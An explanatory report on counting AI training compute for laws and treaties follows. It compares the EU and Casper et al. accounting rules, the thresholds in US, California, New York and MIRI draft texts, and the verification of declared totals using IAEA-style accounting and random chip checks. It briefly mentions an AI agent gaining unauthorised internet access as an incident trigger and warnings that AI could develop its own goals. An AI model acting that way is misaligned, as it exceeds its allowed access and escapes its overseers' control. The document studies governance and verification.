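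A broader standard comes from Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, a workshop paper that does not address any one law. They knew of only two earlier sets of public guidelines, a draft from the Commission and a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all the computing and technical costs that the developer incurs upstream of the final system.
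2. Leave out what it took to make open resources that already existed.
3. Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, if it doesn't also make the model more capable.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where precise figures are unavailable.
5. Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, so that either can trigger a duty.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

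The table applies both sets of rules to the main activities.

| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts, except for work that only reduces risk |
| Abandoned training runs | Apparently excluded, if only people learned from them | Count |
| Generating private training data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts |
| Generating public training data | Excluded | Excluded, with a possible exception for the developer's own recent releases |
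| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Counts, unless the model was already openly available |
| Training a model that scores answers | Excluded | Counts |
| Recalculating results to save memory | Excluded | Counts |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Excluded | Excluded, if the only purpose is to reduce risk |
| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | Counts | Excluded, if capabilities don't improve |

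The Commission leaves out compute that contributed to a model only through lessons people learned, such as exploratory research. A failed run that the developer restarts from scratch seems to fit this description, although the guidelines don't mention such runs. Leaving out small experiments hardly changes the total. To choose the size of its 405B model, Meta first ran trials of between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations, and even a hundred of the largest would add less than 3 per cent to the compute used to train the model. A full-scale run that fails halfway would add about 50 per cent. Exempting such runs would also give developers a reason to call a run a failure and quietly reuse the partly trained model.

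**Synthetic data and fine-tuning.** Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, written by other models or earlier versions of the same model. When fine-tuning Llama, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and used a second model, the reward model, to pick the best. Generating text needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per token. If the answers are of similar length, generating them takes 20 to 60 operations per parameter for each token Meta keeps, compared with 6 for training on it. Applying the token formula only to the final dataset would therefore miss more than three quarters of the operations. The Commission avoids this by also counting the compute used to generate discarded answers. It excludes the compute for training the reward model but does not settle whether to count the compute for scoring answers with it.

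Because public data is exempt, a developer could spend 10^25 operations generating training data, publish the data, and then train on it without counting any of those operations. Casper and colleagues saw the same problem in their own exemption for open resources, and suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released in, say, the six months before the project began.

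**Reinforcement learning.** The general rule in the Commission's annex on training compute would cover both the trial answers and the updates that follow, though the annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning. If the developer trains once on every answer, the total is eight operations per parameter per generated token, with two to generate the token and six to train on it. Discarding answers raises the total for each token kept. Generation often leaves the arithmetic circuits idle while data loads from memory, so a verifier who used the chip-hour method and applied the utilisation from pre-training to these hours would probably count too many operations. Each stage needs its own utilisation figure.

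In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which gives the student some of the teacher's abilities with much less compute. Meta used its 405B model to improve the smaller Llama models during fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter version took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations to pre-train. Adding the teacher's pre-training would bring the total to 3.9 × 10^25, more than 50 times as much. The Commission counts the compute used to generate any private training data but not the compute used to train the teacher. Its draft was broader, and Casper and colleagues had praised it for counting teacher models.

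Casper and colleagues regard distillation as the most important loophole to close. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has a widely quoted training budget of $6 million, but DeepSeek produced it partly by distilling a more powerful model, R1, whose cost is not in that figure. Including the teacher model's compute is not simple, though. DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of V3, so under a careless rule that base would be counted twice. If five models were distilled from one teacher, its training compute would also appear in all five totals, which is fine for judging each model against a limit but not for adding the totals together. A developer that pays to use another company's closed model may not know how much compute was behind the answers. Casper and colleagues would let it estimate the amount from the market price of compute, and their separate cost threshold would catch some of what the estimate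 missed.

Both approaches exclude at least some safety testing from the count, but they differ on training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission counts this training because it updates the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues would exempt it so that a limit on compute doesn't discourage precautions. They accept that the line is hard to draw, since developers can present ordinary improvements as safety work, and would require developers to justify each exemption in their reports. For a treaty, the Commission's rule is easier to check. Counting refusal training also does little to discourage it if it is a small share of the total, as it probably is for most large models.

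The Commission's rules may not be final. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission was to formally adopt the text of 18 July 2025 once the translations were ready. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates for guidelines on general-purpose AI models, 28 April and 18 July 2026, and mentions no change to the counting method. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has also published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study that does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

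### What an outsider could check

A chip's peak speed is the easiest input to check, because manufacturers publish it and a laboratory can test a sample. Anyone can count a model's parameters if its developer has released the files. For a closed model, the verifier would need access to the files or to a trusted program that counts the parameters. Counting the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model takes a little more work, because the number depends on how many experts the router uses.

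The number of training tokens is much harder to establish. The finished parameters don't record how long training lasted, and even the complete dataset doesn't show how many times the model went through it. The Commission's Model G trained on 61 billion tokens but went through them 164 times, for a total of 10 trillion. Someone who counted only the tokens in the dataset would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164. The number of passes is in the developer's training logs, so the verifier has to trust those logs or find a way to test them.

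Inspectors or a cloud provider's bills can confirm the available chip-hours, but usually not which model they were used for. Utilisation is harder to confirm than the chip-hours but easier than the model. Nvidia's public benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B runs 50 training steps and calculates throughput from the time of the last one. With the developer's code and a few hundred chips, a verifier could run a similar test. But a short test wouldn't show how much time the full run lost to breakdowns. The developer could also supply deliberately slow code, since lower measured utilisation would reduce the estimate of operations for the same chip-hours.

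Using both methods makes a false declaration harder to sustain. If Meta had declared only half of Llama's training tokens, it would have had to explain why its chips averaged only about 17 per cent utilisation over 30.84 million chip-hours. It could have blamed poor software or constant breakdowns, but software tests or repair records might have disproved that. A smaller false declaration would be harder to detect, because the unexplained difference in Llama's case is between 4 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 operations, which could have hidden an undeclared run of that size.

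Auditors must rely on the developer's word most for exemptions, because these often depend on the purpose of the computation. An inspector can confirm that 2,000 chips ran for a month, but it is harder to confirm that the run was a failed experiment or that a round of fine-tuning only made the model safer. Casper and colleagues propose that developers report each activity separately, with its purpose, the calculation behind its total, and the evidence for any estimate or exemption. The Commission asks providers to document only their method, assumptions and uncertainty. An itemised report gives an auditor specific claims to compare with logs and bills, although Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it could expose sensitive information.

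The Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Evaluations show what a finished model can do, which is poor evidence of how many operations went into it, so to check a declared total the Commission would rely mainly on its power to demand information from the provider.

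A treaty verifier may have no comparable power over a foreign company and no court to enforce its demands. It would do better with a rule that counts all the compute a project uses, including failed runs and recalculation, and allows exemptions only where records outside the developer's control support them. The totals would be higher than under the Commission's rules, so negotiators would have to set a higher limit.

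## Thresholds and reporting duties in laws and draft treaties

Under the laws passed so far, a developer whose training run crosses a compute threshold must notify an authority or publish its safety plans, but can continue training. A treaty could make crossing the threshold a violation. The most detailed proposal of that kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. It provides the text of an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban large training runs until developers know how to build superintelligent AI safely. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt it soon.

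| Instrument | What it counts, and the level | Who reports to whom | Who checks the number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, models | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer to the Commerce Department | Nobody routinely | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | Peak speed of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast internal links | Owner to the Commerce Department | Nobody routinely | Revoked January 2025 |
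| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Provider to the European Commission, within two weeks | The Commission can demand information | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Developer to the public and the state's emergency office | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Developer to an office in the state's financial regulator | Nobody routinely | Takes effect January 2027 |
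| MIRI draft, training | Ban above 10^24 operations, or 10^23 for further training of a finished model; approval needed above 10^22 | State to a joint technical body, before the run | US and Chinese inspectors at the site | Proposal |
| MIRI draft, clusters | More than 16 H100-equivalents | State to the joint body, with updates at least every 90 days | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Proposal |

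Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028. Their usefulness to a treaty verifier would depend on their scope, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety plan without recalculating any operations.

The strictest and loosest limits in the table differ by a factor of 10,000. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, and ten H100s would take the same time to perform 10^22. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is over the EU's threshold but under California's and New York's.

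### What the laws ask for

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2023. It told companies to report their large training runs, the security around them and the results of safety tests. It also set a separate threshold for clusters, which about 100,000 H100s would have met at their 16-bit peak. The order did not specify a number format, so about 50,000 would have met the threshold at their 8-bit peak. An official could check a cluster against this threshold before anyone had trained anything on it.

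President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A newer order, Executive Order 14409, gives the government a role in overseeing "covered frontier models". However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes that oversight as voluntary, with no licence or clearance required.

California's SB 53 now does some of what the federal order did. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), its threshold covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can't stay under it by dividing the work into stages. Switching to integer arithmetic doesn't help either, because the law counts "integer or floating-point operations". The law doesn't specify how to weight operations in low-precision number formats.

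Developers above the threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a safety framework, update it every year, and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law doesn't require them to file their operation counts. Each developer works out privately whether it is above 10^26 operations, and the state would normally have a reason to check only if something went wrong.

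An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, added a cost test. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The price of a chip-hour could therefore have determined whether the law applied. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, which would cost $139 million at $2 an hour and $97 million at $1.40. As chips became cheaper, the cost test would have exempted larger and larger models. A cost test is even less suitable for a treaty between the United States and China, because a government can subsidise its own data centres.

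### The MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft limits both training runs and unmonitored hardware. Before any training run above 10^22 operations, the state would have to give a joint technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the total operations. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. They would also check that the code used only techniques on an agreed list. Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal unless the joint body had made an exception for something like medical technology or self-driving cars.

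Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban's threshold below the training compute of recent models. They estimate that training took 3 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3, about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They argue that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the threshold too high would be far worse than setting it too low. The margin also accounts for improvements in algorithms.

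By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations. Many have open weights, which anyone can download, so a treaty can't recall them. The draft instead limits further training of any finished model to 10^23 operations. That limit would have applied to R1, which DeepSeek made by further training the base version of V3. The rounded totals for the two models differ by about 10^24 operations, which suggests, very roughly, that the extra training was several times over the limit.

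The hardware limit is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Each state would have 120 days to register its clusters, listing the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would need approval to move chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

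The number 16 follows from the limits on training. At 50 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where the reporting rule applies, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban applies. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but the ban only very slowly. Ten such clusters working together could reach 10^24 in about ten weeks if splitting the work did not slow them down. For this reason the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections between them, or work together on the same job.

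The draft measures capacity by arithmetic speed and by memory, and exceeding either limit is enough to cross the threshold. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Having two limits matters most for China's H20s, which have 96 gigabytes each. It takes 107 of them to exceed the arithmetic limit but only 14 to exceed the memory limit. The draft therefore settles the dispute over how to rate the H20 by using the measure that gives it the higher rating.

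For training runs, the draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer therefore gets no extra allowance for switching to 8-bit arithmetic, and each 32-bit operation presumably counts twice. This is a cautious way to handle different number formats, but the text would still need to define "equivalent".

The draft's definition of a training run covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, but the draft doesn't say whether to add up the compute from successive runs on the same model. Read literally, it would let a developer train a model a hundred times, using just under 10^22 operations each time, without reporting anything. All hundred runs would still take about two years on 16 H100s, and inspectors would probably notice them in a declared facility. Negotiators could close the gap by copying California's rule, which adds later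 training to the original total.

Enforcing the hardware limit would be hard. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They suggest that states could declare their largest sites first, but this would also give them more time to hide the rest.

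*Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example of a much higher cap, with limits of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running a model. The higher training cap would allow the side with more chips to stay ahead, while Scher and colleagues accept that their 10^24 cap would give up the US lead.

### Whether compute is a good measure of risk

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which shares its title with the Joint Research Centre study. They argue that more compute tends to produce more capable models, which can generally do more harm. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, which gives a regulator time to act, and a high threshold exempts nearly all other developers. But they would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve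 a closer look. They say regulators should then use other evidence, such as tests of what a model can do, to decide which precautions it needs.

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the token method, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and the Llama model about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many.

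Later models support her on this point. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took roughly an eighth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and is much better at mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch researchers had earlier estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, after two years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what had once taken 8 × 10^24. Across the plausible range, the latter figure would be between about 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25.

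Post-training can take even less compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open Alibaba model on 1,000 worked solutions generated by a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10^19 operations, a thousandth of the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft. On a 30-question mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 8 to 15. Extending its reasoning before each answer raised the score to 17 without more training.

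That last gain came from inference, which a limit on training doesn't cover. The ARC Prize Foundation found a larger one in December 2024, when it tested OpenAI's o3 on a set of visual puzzles. The model's score rose from 76 to 88 per cent when it used 172 times as much compute per puzzle.

These results don't show that training compute has stopped mattering. Alibaba had already used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train the model that *s1* improved with so little compute, and training the Google model that wrote the solutions took compute too. Reinforcement learning can also be a large part of the total. xAI indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4, released in July 2025. A rule like California's would count both, but a rule that covered only pre-training would miss about half of the compute.

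Some dangerous models need very little compute. A contributor to AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* argues that small, purpose-built models are better at attack and large general ones better at defence. The main example is a drug-discovery model from 2022 with well under 100 million parameters. Researchers reversed its scoring function to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and in six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. These were only predictions, and somebody would still have had to make the molecules. No threshold in the table would have covered the model. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for biological models because of a similar problem. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

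For a domestic regulator, Heim and Koessler's position is the stronger one. A filter that misses some dangerous models is still useful if other laws can deal with them, and the developer of a harmless model that it catches only has to do some paperwork. Under a treaty like MIRI's, however, legality depends on compute, so a harmless run above 10^24 would need an exception while a dangerous one below 10^22 could go ahead without permission.

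Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They limit compute instead, and add a ban on research into better algorithms to keep that limit from weakening. Anyone who wants the limit without the research ban should plan to lower the limit regularly.

### Keeping a threshold up to date

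In September 2026, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security, argued that no single threshold can stay valid. If a threshold is meant to mark a level of capability, the evidence on algorithms supports him. In practice, it then matters who can change the threshold and how quickly they can do so.

A domestic authority can update a threshold fairly easily. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the state's definitions each year, although the legislature would have to adopt them. Hooker suggests thresholds that move automatically, for example by covering a fixed percentage of the models released each year. An automatic threshold wouldn't work well under a ban, because each side would need to know the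 size of the other's models to calculate the limit, and the limit would keep falling if both sides obeyed it.

In the MIRI draft, the head of the joint technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore block a permanent reduction, and the one with better algorithms would have a reason to do so. Negotiators could instead have the threshold fall on a fixed schedule unless both countries agreed to keep it where it was. The schedule might be too fast or too slow, but neither country could block a reduction by withholding approval.

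It isn't clear that Beijing wants a limit. When the heads of US AI companies called for a slower pace in September, China Daily described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. But jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that the article did not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

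### Reporting to a regulator and declaring to a rival

A company that lies to its own government risks a fine, and the regulator doesn't have to convince anyone else that the company's compute figure is right. A rival state can't fine the company and has to consider that the regulator may be lying too. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will play a major role in future AI projects and that the most serious attempts to cheat will come from well-resourced states. The US Commerce Department could certify to Beijing that every American company had stayed below 10^24 operations, but it would issue the same certificate if Washington were running a secret project with one of them. Domestic laws also tend to leave out the work that a rival would worry about most. The EU AI Act, for instance, doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

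Scher and Thiergart expect that, without a ban on large training runs, developers would carry them out in a few large data centres and have little reason to hide them. Under a ban, a developer who broke it would probably spread the work over many small sites. The reports that companies file today are therefore a poor guide to how violations would look under a treaty.

The MIRI draft addresses mistrust by letting each side check for itself, but this gives up much of what made compute attractive as a unit. To confirm a total number of operations, the draft would give the joint body's staff access to all the code and data. The access would be supervised, and inspectors could not take storage devices or data away, but they could still remember useful ideas they had seen. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

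The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 has been cited as a precedent for a numerical cap. It limited underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons, but compliance was hard to measure. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, and the conversion into kilotons depended on the rock at the test site. US officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, while many seismologists thought the officials' conversion was wrong. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed to allow measurements at each other's test sites. Converting chip-hours into operations involves the same kind of uncertainty, because the result depends on how heavily the chips were utilised.

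The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September requires less trust than reporting of training runs would. Paul Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that one likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The affected country might detect the intrusion itself and could compare its own evidence with the notification. It would have no such evidence of a training run that stayed inside the other country's data centre.

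Domestic reporting would still help a treaty, because governments need the information before they can declare it. Even California couldn't list the runs above 10^26 operations without asking developers. According to CNA, China relies on developers' legal duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Unless those duties include counting operations, Beijing would have to add that requirement before it could make a declaration. Both governments could require developers to start keeping the underlying records (chip-hours by chip type, tokens, model size and scheduling logs) now, before they agree on a limit. There would then be less reason to suspect that the records were written to fit the limit.

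## How small a violation an inspector could detect

The limits in current laws and draft treaties range from 10^22 to 10^27 operations. A verifier can enforce a limit only if it would notice a forbidden run of roughly that size. Nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty detecting violations involving plutonium since the 1970s, and their method for calculating the smallest violation they could detect also works for compute.

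### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. Its basic measure is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms.

Even the size of a significant quantity is open to dispute. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, that a 20-kiloton bomb needs about 6 kilograms of plutonium if the builder has little technical skill and about 3 if the builder is highly skilled. If those estimates are right, a highly skilled builder could make two such bombs from a loss of plutonium just short of a significant quantity.

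Inspectors also have to discover a loss early enough for governments to respond. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, pure plutonium compounds in one to three weeks, and the plutonium in spent reactor fuel in one to three months. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) lists the resulting goals for detecting the loss of one significant quantity: within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA can extend these limits in states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

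To look for losses, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 7,500, ships 7,400 and measures 592 at the end, 8 kilograms are unaccounted for. In a plant that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, this difference should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. In a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, the IAEA expects some discrepancy because every measurement has some error.

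In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how large that error would be at Rokkasho, a plant that Japan was planning for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Lyman reports that Miller used an IAEA formula:

Smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × plutonium processed between inventories

The 3.29 combines two requirements. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors have to ignore any shortfall below 1.645 standard deviations of the measurement error. To be detected 95 per cent of the time, a real diversion has to exceed that threshold by a further 1.645 standard deviations. With a measurement error of 1 per cent and one inventory a year, Miller calculated that the smallest diversion inspectors could detect at Rokkasho with this reliability was 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities. That figure implies that the plant would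 process about 7,500 kilograms a year, with a standard deviation of about 75 kilograms.

The IAEA's 2022 glossary still gives 1 per cent as the expected error for plutonium reprocessing. Inspectors use seals and cameras as well as accounting. But Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that by 1991 the IAEA had dropped a relaxed goal based on this formula. Some people presented the change as a tightening of standards, but Lyman thought it could equally be a way to conceal how poorly accounting performed.

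He also describes a discrepancy at a fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, where 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994. Powder stuck inside the equipment could have explained all of it, but the instrument for measuring that powder had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that 8 kilograms were missing. The operator at first refused to cut the equipment open, but eventually spent $100 million cleaning and replacing it. The discrepancy didn't fall below 10 kilograms until November 1996.

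### The same calculation for a data centre

Inspectors can count chips. If a site has declared 100,000 serial numbers, they should find 100,000 chips, and a missing one needs an explanation. Accounting for their use is more like accounting for a liquid. The verifier estimates how much compute the declared work should have taken, but the estimate never exactly matches the total because utilisation varies and sensors are imprecise.

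A site with 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year (100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds). A 5 per cent error in that total is about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the threshold of 10^26 in California's and New York's laws.

If the 5 per cent is a standard deviation, like the errors in the IAEA's glossary, the verifier could not enforce a limit of 10^26 at this site. Multiplying the standard deviation by 3.29 gives a detection limit of 2.1 × 10^26. If the alarm is set to go off falsely 5 per cent of the time, a hidden run of 10^26 would trigger it slightly less than half the time. A hidden run of 10^25 would trigger it about 7 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if there were no violation.

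The table shows how the detection limit changes with fleet size, error and reporting period, all at 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100s | Reporting period | Standard error | Total operations | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One year | 5% | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | One year | 5% | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | One year | 1% | 1.3 × 10^27 | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 30 days | 5% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
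| 100,000 | 30 days | 1% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 1,000,000 | One year | 1% | 1.3 × 10^28 | 4.2 × 10^26 |

The smallest violation an inspector could detect grows in proportion to the fleet's total compute. Replacing the H100s with the same number of B200s would make it about 2.3 times as large. A fixed threshold therefore becomes harder to enforce as data centres grow and chips improve.

To detect a hidden run of 10^25 operations at the 100,000-chip site from annual accounts, the verifier would need a standard error of about 0.24 per cent. The lowest expected error in the IAEA's glossary is 0.2 per cent, for uranium enrichment. The MIRI draft's ban begins at 10^24, and detecting a run of that size would require an error of 0.024 per cent. Even the 5 per cent assumed in this example may be optimistic. The two methods of counting the operations behind Llama 3.1 405B differed by 10 to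 25 per cent, though a verifier with access to logs should do better than an outsider working from Meta's published figures.

More frequent reports help most against quick violations. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material in a single action, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. A developer could similarly spread a run of 10^25 operations over a year. The run would need only about 800 of the site's 100,000 chips and would use about 8 × 10^23 operations a month, far below the monthly limit.

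The verifier can look for this by adding up the monthly discrepancies. If the errors in different months are independent, they partly cancel, and the error for the whole year falls from 5 per cent to about 1.4 per cent, which lowers the annual detection limit to about 6 × 10^25. But a verifier who overestimates how much compute the operator's chatbot needs will probably make the same mistake every month. Those errors don't cancel, so the annual limit stays at 2.1 × 10^26.

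Annual accounts would also come too late. The site could perform 10^25 operations in about three days if it used all its chips, so even monthly accounts might expose a violation only after the model was finished. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can in principle recover it, but they might not be able to recover a forbidden model because its developer can copy the file anywhere.

False alarms are a further problem. If 100 sites each report monthly, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent produces about 60 false alarms a year, each of which could look like an accusation. Reducing the rate to 1 per cent cuts the number to 12 but raises the detection limit by about a fifth. Lyman wanted nuclear inspectors to accept more false alarms, as airports did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That is reasonable where staff can resolve an alarm by opening a bag. At Tokaimura, the operator could at least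 take the equipment apart and weigh what was inside. Computation leaves no material to weigh, so if nobody kept reliable records at the time, inspectors may never find out what the chips were doing.

### Random checks of individual chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to create such records. (Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind trained in 2022.) During training, each chip holds some of the model's parameters in memory. At random moments, software built into the chip would save a copy of those parameters and compute a digital fingerprint of it. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip or a server the inspector trusts would keep the fingerprint. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless parameters just before each copy.

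Inspectors would then choose chips at random, confirm each one's serial number, read its stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. They could do this at the data centre, or the owner could remove the storage drives and send the chips to a neutral site. The owner would have to produce training records that account for every fingerprint. If the training run behind a fingerprint broke the rules, authentic records would show it, and the owner's failure to produce them would itself be suspicious.

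This scheme needs far fewer checks than there are chips, because a large training run uses many chips and the inspector has to find only one of them. Suppose a forbidden run occupies 1 per cent of the chips and every check of one of those chips exposes it. A single random check misses the run with a probability of 0.99, and 300 checks all miss it with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 0.05. So 300 checks find the run with 95 per cent probability. In general:

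Number of checks = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

If a forbidden run uses a small share q of the chips, an inspector needs about 3 ÷ q checks for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. That is about 30 checks for a run on 10 per cent of the chips and about 3,000 for a run on 0.1 per cent.

The size of the fleet affects the number of checks only by changing the share of chips that a violation uses. A run of 10^25 operations in 30 days needs about 9,600 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. That is nearly 10 per cent of the chips at a site with 100,000, and 30 checks would be enough there. In a worldwide fleet of ten million chips it is about 0.1 per cent, and the inspector would need about 3,100 checks.

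Shavit's own formula adds the length of the run and the chance that a chip saved no copy:

s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × M)))] × (M ÷ T)

- s is the number of chips to check in each monitoring period of M days
- H is the number of operations in the run, and T is its length in days
- a is the number of operations a chip can perform per day, and C is the number of chips the owner has
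- f is the average number of copies each chip saves per day

H ÷ aT is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in T days, and dividing it by C gives their share of the fleet. The term with e is the probability that a chip saved at least one copy during the monitoring period. Shavit assumes one copy every ten days on average and a 30-day period, so this probability is 95 per cent.

The next table gives Shavit's results for detecting a run within 30 days of its end, with 90 per cent probability.

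| Operations in the run | Checks per year, 100,000 chips | Checks per year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures overstate the number of checks needed if the developer gets less than the full peak speed of an H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run takes 2.5 times as many chip-days, and about 310 checks would be enough instead of 771. But the figures are too low in another respect. Copies from the first H operations don't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped at the limit, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. A verifier who wants to catch runs of 10^25 has to set H at 5 × 10^24, which doubles the number of checks. To catch a run before it reaches the limit, the verifier has to set H lower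 still and check chips continuously.

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch runs of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector handled 1,000, that would take 232 people, compared with the IAEA's 280 active inspectors in 2021. More chips or faster ones would require more checks, and therefore more inspectors.

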